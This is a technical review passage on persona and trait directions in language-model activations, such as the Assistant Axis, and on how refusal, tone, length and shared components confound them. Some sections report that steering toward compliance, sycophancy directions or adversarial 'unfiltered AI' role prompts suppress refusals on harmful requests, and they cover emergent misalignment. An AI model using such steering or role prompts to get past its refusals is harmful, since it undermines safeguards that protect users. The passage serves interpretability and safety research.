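The Assistant Axis is the assistant-to-character direction that Lu and colleagues used to monitor conversations. They made it for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 275 roles that ranged from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. A language model wrote five system prompts for each role, and each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. For the default, the models answered those questions under four neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt.

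A judge sorted the role answers by whether the model fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying itself as an AI, or didn't play it. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for full and partial role-playing separately, so one role could yield two vectors. They dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 377 to 463 role vectors per model. They did not subtract a negative arm from these averages.

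They next subtracted the mean of all the role vectors and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the roles differ. The first component had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. This component was similar in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models.

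The default assistant lay almost at the end of this first component, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. It was not extreme on any of the next nine components, where it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest edge.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means, the average default activation minus the average activation for fully played roles. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The axis doesn't depend heavily on using all 275 roles. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) contrasts the assistant with only five roles and reports a cosine of 0.831 with the published axis, but some agreement was inevitable because those five roles came from the far end of that axis.

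If every role prompt changed the activations by the same amount, subtracting the mean role vector would remove that change from the first component, but the Assistant Axis would keep all of it, because the default answers came without a role. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71, so the first component accounts for about half of the Assistant Axis's squared length, and up to about half of the axis could be something other than the main difference between roles. Having a system prompt can explain little of this, because four of the five default conditions also had one.

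The first component may still partly reflect departure from the default, because the role vectors include full and partial versions of the same roles, which differ in whether the model still called itself an AI. That difference alone would create variation along an axis from assistant to character.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with vectors for 240 traits, made from pairs of opposing prompts. The main component ran from traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious to traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. In Qwen, the vectors for "transparent" and "grounded" pointed toward the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, and those for "enigmatic" and "subversive" pointed away from it. Lu and colleagues take this as further evidence that models represent how assistant-like a character is. But the same arrangement would appear if one prompt in each pair departed further than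 the other from the model's default behavior. The default matches the prompt for calm but the opposite of the prompt for flippancy, so the two vectors would contain this departure with opposite signs.

### Artefact or real dimension of character

The Assistant Axis could be an artefact of assigning roles. In every role prompt, researchers instruct the model to do something unusual, and the axis might simply reflect that it is doing so. The axis could also be a real dimension of character, along which a model can move for any reason. Researchers should remove the axis from their trait directions if it is an artefact, but if it is real, removing it would discard part of the relationship between traits such as calm and flippancy.

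Several findings are hard to explain purely as an artefact of role prompting. Some assigned roles, such as generalist and interpreter, produce activations very similar to the default, so a role prompt alone is not enough to move a model far. Models also move along the axis without an assigned role. Lu and colleagues gave a model no system prompt and had another model play the user. The projection stayed near the assistant end in coding conversations but drifted away in ones that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection. This relationship could partly reflect topic and tone, which also differ between the default answers and those of a bard or a ghost.

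Ordinary dialogues also give some evidence that the dimension is real. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) estimates a direction for the user's side of a conversation from exchanges between users and assistants. The directions for most assistant-like traits, such as accommodating and cooperative, point away from it. The cosines are modest, but most have the sign expected if the dimension is real.

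The axis also affects base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Lu and colleagues took axes from the trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used them to steer the base versions. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Some of what the axis contains therefore exists before a model has an assistant character to depart from. The first component in base Gemma also had a cosine of 0.93 with the one in the trained version, but this is weaker evidence because both models processed the same text, which the trained version had written.

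If the dimension is real, it may not be specific to character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that internal features associated with storytelling also move a model from the assistant toward role-play. The paper suggests that a model may distinguish the assistant from a role partly in the same way as it distinguishes the assistant from a story. It is also hard to tell from the axis what kind of character has replaced the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers.

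*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a similar limit in a study of how a model's characters recognise text. Of the 23 characters compared as reference points, the assistant ranked in the top three for seven of eight distinctive characters, but between 15th and 22nd for characters that resemble it. Distance from the default may therefore be informative about unusual characters but much less informative about differences between ordinary ones.

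Other findings support the artefact reading. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component among roles did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest, and the default did not lie at one end. The difference of means still gave an axis there, but it always gives some direction, whether or not that direction corresponds to a major dimension. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that no role vector had a cosine above 0.17, in absolute value, with a sycophancy direction made by contrasting examples. The role vectors did resemble one another, sometimes regardless of their meaning. In Gemma, the judge was closer to the peacekeeper, with a cosine of 0.65, than to the sceptic or the devil's advocate, although the paper groups the judge with those two as critical roles. A component that comes from assigning roles would explain this, but judges and peacekeepers may also have more in common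 than the grouping suggests.

In the most direct comparison between prompting and training, Kim and Choi also fine-tuned models to name a favourite animal, without any system prompt. Any shift these models shared also appeared in control models trained on the same answer format with random animals. The large shared component therefore came from the trait prompts, and training the trait without a prompt did not produce it. However, this training mostly taught the models to produce the first fragment of the animal's name, so it hardly tested a change of character.

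A better test would fine-tune models to behave like many different characters, with no prompt assigning a role. Judges would then rate how far each model has departed from the assistant. If the axis is a real dimension, these ratings should match the models' projections on it. Researchers could also write role prompts that describe the model's ordinary behaviour in detail. If the axis is an artefact, these prompts would still move the activations toward the other roles. Placebo prompts, which give an instruction unrelated to any trait, would help separate the effect of a role from the effect of instructions in general.

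Base models offer another test because they have no trained assistant character to depart from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for only four traits from base models, by describing a person called Alex and having the model continue the text. For "evil", one description has Alex intent on causing harm and the other gives him a strong ethical compass, so both assign a definite character. If a few hundred directions extracted this way still had a main component running from calm to flippant, departure from the trained assistant could not be the cause.

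## Refusal, tone and response length

A trait prompt can also change whether the model answers, how it sounds and how much it writes. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee et al., 2026) describes a case where all three changed. A user asked for a long medical case study of a named woman. With no assigned role, the model refused. When the request gave it the role of "Medical Researcher", it wrote a detailed clinical report with unsupported citations. A difference of means over pairs like this one would contain refusal, clinical tone and length as well as anything specific to medical researchers.

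### When one arm answers and the other refuses

Refusal enters a direction when one arm contains more refusals than the other, and its sign depends on what the model refuses. If the questions are harmless and the positive prompt tells the model to be malicious, the model may refuse the role, so refusal enters the "evil" direction with a positive sign. If the questions are harmful, the model may answer them in the positive arm but refuse or moralise in the negative arm, so refusal enters with a negative sign. The same "evil" prompts could therefore produce opposite refusal components when used with different questions.

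Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model refuses 40% of harmful questions in the negative arm and 5% in the positive arm. If a refusal lies 2 units from an answer along an axis perpendicular to the trait, the positive arm's mean is 0.7 lower than the negative arm's on that axis. If it is also 1.0 higher on the trait axis, the extracted direction is (1.0, -0.7), which has a cosine of 0.82 with the trait. A fine-tuned variant that moves one unit away from refusal would then score 0.57 higher on "evil" without becoming more malicious.

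*Anatomy of Post-Training* drops refusals before averaging, which removes only the clear cases. An answer that lectures the user before helping may still pass. Like other filters, this one can also leave different questions in the two arms. Nghiem and colleagues avoid filtering by reading the activation just before the answer, but activations at that point can already differ in ways related to refusing.

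*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) measured such differences in three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. With no trait assigned, Cao averaged the activation at the last prompt token over harmful requests and over benign ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a harmful-benign axis. Cao then gave the models harmful requests under system prompts for adversarial roles (such as an unfiltered AI), ordinary occupations (such as a paediatrician) and personality traits (such as agreeableness). Most of these system prompts moved the harmful requests toward the benign end of the axis.

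On average, a trait prompt also reversed the model's decision to answer or refuse for 9% to 18% of harmful requests, depending on the model, and for 11% to 21% of benign ones. Prompts for ordinary occupations and personality traits had this effect, as did prompts for adversarial roles. A researcher who uses harmful questions to extract a trait such as agreeableness may therefore also pick up a change in refusal, unless the opposed prompt causes an equal change.

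Four dimensions held 77% to 79% of the variance in the shifts that the trait prompts caused. The analysis first subtracts the average shift, which removes whatever all the prompts had in common, so this figure describes only how the shifts differ from one another. It is not the share of each shift that lay along the harmful-benign axis. Because Cao used only 15 traits, four dimensions would have held at least 29% of the variance whatever the data looked like.

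A training experiment gives some evidence that this four-dimensional subspace matters for refusal. Cao trained Llama-3.2-3B to keep its activations in the subspace close to what they are without a trait prompt. The share of harmful requests on which a trait prompt reversed the decision fell from 12.4% to 5.7%. The same training with a random four-dimensional subspace lowered it to 8.5%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on using this particular subspace. The axis is also only a proxy for refusal, because it separates harmful requests from benign ones. A prompt about a paediatrician might move a request along it just by adding harmless subject matter.

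### Whether refusal depends on character

Steering along a trait direction can change refusal a lot even when that direction has a low cosine with a refusal direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) made one direction for a compliant character and another for refusal, the latter from harmful and harmless requests. The cosine between them was -0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and -0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the refusal direction accounts for only about 3% and 8% of the compliance direction's squared length. Steering toward compliance still lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. However, more than half of Llama's steered answers were incoherent, so much of its drop in refusals came from incoherent text rather than compliance.

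Zhong and Li argue that the model still identifies requests it should refuse, but the compliant character suppresses the refusal in later layers. When they removed the compliance direction from Llama's activations, refusal returned to 97%. This is weak evidence, because they removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which undoes the steering. Removing it two layers later is a better test. Refusal then returned to 86% in Llama, while removing a random direction at that layer left it at 2%. In Qwen, refusal returned to 76%, slightly above the rate without steering.

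Refusing less is arguably part of compliance, the trait in this study. Zhong and Li's extraction questions included requests for facts without warnings or caveats, which a compliant character would be expected to go along with. For a trait such as playfulness, the same drop in refusals would be a confound.

A single refusal direction may also miss some refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals that result from safety training with refusals that a model is instructed to give. For example, a model told to decline everything will not explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Wang and colleagues extracted subspaces of one to five dimensions for each kind of refusal in two models and tested how well they controlled refusal. One dimension was enough for safety refusals, but even five did not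 reliably capture instructed refusals. Part of the shortfall in the smaller model came from incoherent text, which counted as a failure.

Trait prompts are instructions, so the refusals they cause may resemble the second case more than the first. If a prompt tells a model to be guarded or unhelpful, the resulting direction could contain a lot of refusal and still have low cosine similarity to a refusal direction extracted from harmful requests.

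### Tone

Tone is hard to separate from a trait because models show traits such as warmth and arrogance mostly through their wording. But a prompt can also change tone in ways the trait doesn't require. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that answers written in expert roles often had more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations. The answers seemed more expert, but apparently more because of their style than because their facts were better.

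Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared character with style while keeping the text fixed. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote each answer once under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so differences in wording, length and refusal could not affect the contrast.

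Nadaf made similar contrasts for style and for topic, using the same number of prompt variants, and repeated them in four domains, including code and sports. Each contrast gave a four-dimensional subspace per domain. Nadaf also combined the domains into an eight-dimensional core for persona, one for style and one for topic. The overlap between two subspaces of $k$ dimensions is the average squared cosine

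$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between their best-matching directions. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Two random subspaces of eight dimensions in this model's 5,120-dimensional activation space overlap at about 8/5,120, or 0.0016.

| Subspaces compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Style in one domain and style in another | 0.801 |
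| Persona in one domain and persona in another | 0.513 |
| Persona core and style core | 0.182 |
| Persona core and topic core | 0.097 |
| Two random eight-dimensional subspaces | 0.0016 |

The overlap between the persona core and the style core was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The first two rows could suggest instead that the persona subspaces resemble each other only because they all contain style. But those rows show overlap between domains, which measures how much a contrast changes from one subject to another. Style scores high on this measure because the difference between formal and casual language is much the same in medicine as in code.

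That is still more than 100 times the random level and corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.43. The persona core therefore has a stylistic part, even though the text was the same in both arms. Some of the overlap may come from constructing every contrast the same way, since persona and topic also overlapped at 0.097. The usual recipe lets the model write different answers in each arm, and those answers can also differ in tone, so ordinary trait directions could contain more style than Nadaf's. The study covers one model and one contrast of character, and its style core covers only the styles that Nadaf chose.

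Tone may also enter different trait directions through the same parts of a model. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of six directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a chronically helpless "loser" character. They averaged over all the tokens of each answer. In both models, the directions changed gradually through the early layers and sharply at one layer, then stayed nearly constant.

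Each layer has a few dozen attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Izawa and colleagues measured how much each head in the critical layer contributed to each direction. The same three heads stood out for all six traits. Steering only these heads raised the trait scores and damaged the text less than steering the whole activation did. The researchers call these Style Modulation Heads because the heads mainly affected style and had little effect on facts or instruction-following.

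The name goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Heads that carried character in general would also leave factual content unchanged, and a judge who scores an answer as evil may be reacting to a sneering tone. The result for hallucination weakly supports the style interpretation. Hallucination is the least stylistic of the six traits, and in Qwen it was the only one for which a different layer worked best, though Llama had no such exception. If the heads do carry style, then directions for traits as different as evil and passion partly reflect the same stylistic source.

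### How length enters an average

The usual recipe averages activations over an answer's tokens, so extra tokens alone don't make the average larger. But length still matters if later tokens have different activations from early ones. They often will, because an answer may open by addressing the question, continue with steps and examples, and close with caveats.

Suppose the activation along some axis is 1 for the first 50 tokens of any answer and 0 after that. A 50-token answer averages 1 on this axis and a 200-token answer averages 0.25. If the positive answers are long and the negative ones short, the direction gets a component of -0.75, even if every long answer begins with the same words as its short partner.

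Trait prompts often change response length. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* reports that assigning a role made answers longer, and Ji and colleagues found the same. In one of their examples, a user asked for a regular expression, a short pattern for searching text. Without a role, the model wrote only the pattern, but as an "analyst" it added an introduction, an explanation and notes on usage.

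Researchers can avoid the averaging problem by reading a single token. Wu and Henriksson computed directions from the average over the prompt, the average over the answer and the last token of the prompt, but used the average over the answer in their experiments. The answer hasn't started at the last token of the prompt, so its length can't affect the average. However, the model may already represent how much it is about to write.

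Another option is to average over the same number of tokens in every answer. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tried this in a study of attention heads that seemed to respond to unfairness. Unfair answers averaged 25 tokens and fair ones 49. Length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.835 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the heads might have been responding to length. Scoring only 12 tokens of every answer hardly changed the correlation that had raised this suspicion.

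That result doesn't settle the question, because the unfair answers were still the short ones. A fixed window ensures that all answers are averaged over the same stretch of text, but it can't separate two properties that nearly always occur together. The paper eventually rejected the length explanation, although several of its other checks had also supported it. A strong association with length is a reason to investigate a direction, but it doesn't prove that the direction measures length.

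### Length as a confound or as a consequence

Length is a confound if it differs between the arms for reasons unrelated to the trait, for example if the positive prompts asked for detail and the negative prompts didn't. But length can also be a consequence of the trait, since a pedantic character explains more than a laconic one. Statisticians call this kind of intermediate step a mediator. Controlling for length makes a measurement of the trait more accurate if length is a confound, but removes part of the trait's effect if length is a mediator.

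Ji and colleagues compared answers with and without a role on tasks taken from real conversations. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. They adjusted for length in two ways. They kept only pairs in which the answer with a role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the one without, and they fitted a regression that included the difference in log length. The table gives the effect of a role in the Qwen3.5 models, where roles lengthened answers the most.

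| Quality | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Regression on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Complete procedures | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Correct domain claims | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 | +0.121 |
| No unsupported specifics | -0.06 | +0.05 | -0.009 |

After adjusting for length, the gains in expert depth and complete procedures shrink by more than half but remain, so longer answers don't fully explain them. For correct claims and consistency, restricting the comparison to pairs of similar length leaves most of the gains in place, while the regression removes about two thirds of them. Neither method is clearly right, because the role may have hardly changed anything in pairs where it hardly changed the length, and the regression assumes a simple relationship between length and quality.

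The small increase in unsupported claims disappears when the analysis adjusts for response length. Ji and colleagues treat length as a mediator and don't conclude that the increase was spurious, because the role causes the model to elaborate, which gives it more opportunities to make unsupported claims. Models with a role also broke explicit formatting rules much more often, but length explained almost none of this effect. The odds ratio for following a rule changed only from 0.124 to 0.127 when the analysis included length.

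Length can confound a trait direction even when it mediates the effect of the prompt, because the prompt may lengthen answers independently of the trait. Ji and colleagues wanted to know what a role prompt does, so any extra length it causes is part of the effect they were studying. For trait directions, the adjustments in the table can't show whether the prompt lengthens answers through the trait or independently of it. They also concern the answers and not the activations, so they don't show how much of a typical trait direction consists of length.

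Response length belongs in a direction for verbosity and probably doesn't belong in one for honesty. For thoroughness or empathy, that depends on whether the researcher counts a longer answer as part of the behaviour.

### Elaboration across 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on length. It covers 67 behaviours, from debugging persistence to empathy and strictness of refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference of means over about 50 prompt pairs, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They read the activation at the last token of the prompt, so differences in answer length could not affect the directions through averaging.

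The main experiment used only directions that changed the corresponding behaviour as intended when used for steering. There were 52 of these in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The researchers steered with each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, which included coding problems, angry complaints and borderline harmful requests. They generated four answers to each prompt at each strength, about 128,000 per model. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

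The effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

where $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of the score for $j$ on prompt $p$ as the steering gets stronger, and $w_i$ is the range of strengths that leaves the text intact. Between 33% and 50% of these cross-effects were statistically significant. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering toward minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

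One pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the cross-effects in all three models. Ong and colleagues describe it as elaboration versus terseness, with initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end and punchy wording and minimal answers at the other. The judge giving similar scores to similar behaviours doesn't fully explain this pattern, because the main pattern in unsteered answers explained only 9% to 10% of the variance.

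Answer length explains only a small part of the cross-effects. To test whether they arise because the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the researchers measured how much each direction changed answer length ($a_i$) and how strongly each score varied with length without steering ($b_j$). If length were the whole explanation, the products $a_i b_j$ should predict the cross-effects, but they explained only 11%, 17% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The dominant pattern also remained after the usual effect of length was removed from every score, and it then explained 71% to 76% of the variance.

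Length may still be important, because a direction's position on the dominant pattern had a correlation of 0.93 or 0.94 with how much it changed the length of the answers. Directions that lengthened the answers also increased initiative and examples, but not by the amounts that length alone would predict. The simplest explanation is that steering makes the model elaborate, and the judge responds to the added content as well as the number of words.

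We can't tell from this whether elaboration is a confound or a consequence of the behaviour. Taking initiative requires saying more, so a good initiative direction should lengthen answers. But the prompts that elicited a behaviour may also have called for fuller answers than the prompts that suppressed it, which would add elaboration to the directions for a reason unrelated to the behaviour. Either way, reading the activation before the answer did not keep elaboration out of the results.

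In about half of the significant cross-effects, most of the effect remained after Ong and colleagues removed the dominant pattern. In the Gemma models, safety behaviours depended on that pattern less than other behaviours did. The scores come mainly from one judge. A second judge agreed closely with it (a rank correlation of 0.93), but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement reached the target of 0.70 on only four.

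### What cosines predicted

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between two directions poorly predicted how much steering with one changed the behaviour associated with the other. For behaviours they had held out, the ordinary cosine explained 6% of the variance in these cross-effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several modified versions reached 23%.

Part of the reason is that the cosine of two directions is the same in either order, but the effect of steering can depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like this. For those pairs, the sign of the cosine can match only one of the two effects.

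Removing the component shared by all the directions did not consistently help. In Gemma-3-12B, it raised the variance explained from 1% to 23%, as if the shared component had been obscuring useful information. In Qwen, it lowered the figure from 19% to 3%, so the shared component had carried most of the information there.

Ong and colleagues did better with a method that treats the two behaviours differently. They used unsteered text to estimate how a change at the steering layer usually affects a later layer, and trained a linear probe at that later layer to recognise each behaviour. For the largest predicted effects, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its advantage over the cosine was clearer for ranking the effects than for predicting their signs, where the difference could have been due to chance.

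Cosine with the refusal direction also failed to predict how steering would affect refusal. A useful predictor would have shown a positive correlation, with directions that point toward refusal increasing it. The correlations were -0.22, -0.13 and -0.11, and the upper limits of their 95% confidence intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19. The data therefore rule out a moderate positive relationship, but not a weak one.

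*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found the opposite. Directions that pointed away from refusal, such as one for sycophancy, made harmful requests more likely to succeed, while directions that pointed toward refusal made them less likely to. The results may differ because *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls* counted successful attacks, whereas Ong and colleagues averaged a refusal score over many kinds of prompt, most of which gave the model little reason to refuse. A direction's cosine with refusal may therefore be informative about its effect on clearly harmful requests. But a low cosine does not guarantee that a trait direction leaves refusal unchanged. Zhong and Li's compliance direction had a large effect even though its cosine with refusal was only -0.18 in Llama.

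## Why directions from one template overlap

Two trait directions can overlap because the traits are related or because the extraction method introduced a shared component into both directions. Algebra shows how large a shared component must be to produce a given cosine.

### A shared component and a specific part

Write the direction for trait $t$ as a sum of two vectors:

$$V_t = c + s_t$$

Here $c$ is the shared component, which is the same for every trait, and $s_t$ is the part specific to trait $t$. Suppose that $c$ is perpendicular to all the specific parts and that these all have the same length $\lVert s \rVert$. When we multiply out the dot product of two directions, the terms that mix $c$ with a specific part are zero, which leaves

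$$\cos(V_a, V_b) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2 + s_a \cdot s_b}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2}$$

If the traits are unrelated and their specific parts are perpendicular, then $s_a \cdot s_b = 0$ and

$$\cos(V_a, V_b) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2} = f$$

The cosine equals $f$, the fraction of the squared length that comes from the shared component. If the shared component is half as long as the specific part, the cosine is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If they are equally long, it is 0.5, and if the shared component is twice as long, it is 4/5 = 0.8.

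If the specific parts have a cosine $\rho$ with each other, the formula becomes

$$\cos(V_a, V_b) = f + (1 - f)\rho$$

| Shared fraction $f$ | Opposite traits ($\rho = -1$) | Unrelated traits ($\rho = 0$) | Related traits ($\rho = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | -0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A shared component can therefore make opposite traits look unrelated or even similar. If it makes up half of each direction's squared length, two exactly opposite traits have a cosine similarity of 0. If it makes up 80%, they have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and every other pair falls between 0.6 and 1.

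In Kim and Choi's number-list experiments, even prompts about love and hatred changed the activations in similar ways.

*ORBIT* (2026), a method for steering several behaviours at once, may provide a milder case. The paper reports a cosine of about -0.52 between its honesty and dishonesty vectors, although one might expect a value near -1. If the vectors were exact opposites apart from a shared component, that component would need to make up 24% of each vector's squared length to produce this cosine. Noise in the vectors, or honesty and dishonesty prompts that don't quite mirror each other, would also move the cosine away from -1.

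The shared component can also enter two directions with opposite signs. Then $f$ becomes $-f$ in the formula, and unrelated traits look opposed. In the invented impolite and calm directions from earlier, (1.2, 0.7) and (1.2, -0.7), the departure component accounted for 25% of each direction's squared length. Even if impoliteness and calm were unrelated, the two directions would have a cosine of -0.25.

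### Three sources of overlap

The formula applies whether $c$ comes from the extraction template, a general tendency of the model's activations to point the same way, or a real relationship between the traits.

The template adds to every direction whatever differs between the arms regardless of the trait, such as obedience, departure from the default, tone and length. The template also includes the character the model has during extraction, usually the default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* repeated the extraction after prompting a model to take on other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and the changes were consistent across traits. This would be expected if changing one element of the template changed a component shared by all the directions.

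Trait directions tend to overlap in general because activations vary much more along some directions than others, a property called anisotropy. If a model's activations vary far more along one axis than the rest, the mean activations of almost any two sets of answers will differ somewhat along it. Two trait directions computed as differences of means can then both lie largely on that axis, even if their prompts have nothing in common.

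Some directions overlap because the traits themselves are related, and this is the overlap researchers want to measure. *ORBIT* reports a cosine of 0.76 between the directions for deception and dishonesty, while most of the cosines among its 13 traits are small. Since the two words mean almost the same thing, a low cosine would have been a reason to doubt the method.

Cosines often aren't enough to identify the source of an overlap. Nghiem and colleagues compared their seven directions in four models and found two groups: honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility in one, and sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence in the other. The average cosine was positive within each group and negative between them. One explanation is that the model represents desirable traits as belonging together. Another is that the directions include a departure from the assistant's default behavior, which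 would have opposite signs in the two groups if the assistant already shows the desirable traits.

The average cosines allow a rough test of this second explanation. Suppose one shared component causes all the overlap and makes up the same fraction of every direction within a group. Then the average cosine within each group equals that group's fraction, and the average cosine between the groups should be minus the square root of the product of the two fractions.

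| Model | Within desirable group | Within other group | Between groups | Predicted between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.37 | 0.29 | -0.38 | -0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.38 | 0.21 | -0.34 | -0.28 |
| Qwen | 0.24 | 0.01 | -0.20 | -0.04 |
| Gemma | 0.38 | 0.37 | -0.45 | -0.37 |

In three of the models, a single component comes close to reproducing the averages, and the remaining gap could arise because the component is larger in some directions than in others. A single component does not reproduce the averages in Qwen, where the three directions in the second group barely overlap on average but still point away from the desirable traits. Particular pairs of traits in Qwen are probably opposed for reasons specific to those pairs.

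Nghiem and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase all 70 system prompts and extracted the directions again. The new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the originals, so the exact wording matters fairly little. But the paraphrases kept the behaviour, polarity and intensity of each prompt, so they would also have kept any departure from the default.

### Whitening

Researchers can correct for anisotropy by whitening, which rescales the activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a large sample of activations (a table of how much each number varies and how it varies with the others), whitening replaces each vector $v$ by

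$$v_{\text{white}} = \Sigma^{-1/2} v$$

Whitening divides the part of $v$ along each main axis of variation by the standard deviation of the activations along that axis. For example, suppose that activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the other two. Two trait directions, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0.9. Whitening turns them into (0.3, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.08. The component they share, 3, is small relative to the first axis's standard deviation, so after whitening it adds little to the cosine.

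Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each dataset, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned answers. They didn't instruct the models to be misaligned, so any overlap between these directions can't come from following an instruction to show a trait.

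The financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that much of the original overlap was anisotropy. Whitening does not reduce every cosine to nearly zero. The misalignment directions in the base and instruction-tuned models had a cosine of 0.80 before whitening and 0.31 after it, and the code and medical directions still had a cosine of 0.27 after whitening. Directions from several copies trained on insecure code with different random seeds had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another, so 0.27 indicates a modest but real overlap.

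They also checked whether the training method could explain the overlap. The code direction came from a model in which training changed only a small set of added weights, and the other three came from models in which it changed all the weights. If the method caused the overlap, those three directions should have resembled one another most. Instead, the largest whitened cosine was between the code and medical advice directions, which came from models trained with different methods.

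The drop in overlap from 0.57 to 0.04 after whitening shows that the overlap lay along directions in which activations vary a lot. The overlap could still reflect a real similarity. For example, bad financial advice and bad sports advice both encourage recklessness, and if activations vary strongly with the recklessness of an answer, whitening shrinks that similarity along with the rest of the overlap.

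Whitening also doesn't specifically target the template's effect. If researchers estimate $\Sigma$ from ordinary answers, among which obedience to a trait prompt hardly varies, whitening divides the obedience component by a small standard deviation and makes it larger. A standard deviation of 0.5 on that axis would double the component.

### Nearly independent frameworks

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that some sets of traits give nearly perpendicular directions, which would be impossible if every direction from one template contained a large shared component. Across three model families, the vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs types had an effective rank of 97% to 99%, while those for an ad hoc collection of traits had an effective rank of 85%. The choice of traits affected effective rank more than the choice of model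 did.

Effective rank measures how many independent dimensions a set of vectors really uses. One common definition starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe how far the set extends along each of its main axes, and turns them into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank of five vectors of equal length is 5 if they are perpendicular to each other and 1 if they are identical. Dividing it by the number of vectors gives a percentage.

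A high percentage sounds as if it rules out a shared component, but the measure falls slowly. The table applies the definition to five directions whose specific parts are perpendicular:

| Shared fraction $f$ | Cosine between any two directions | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 76% |

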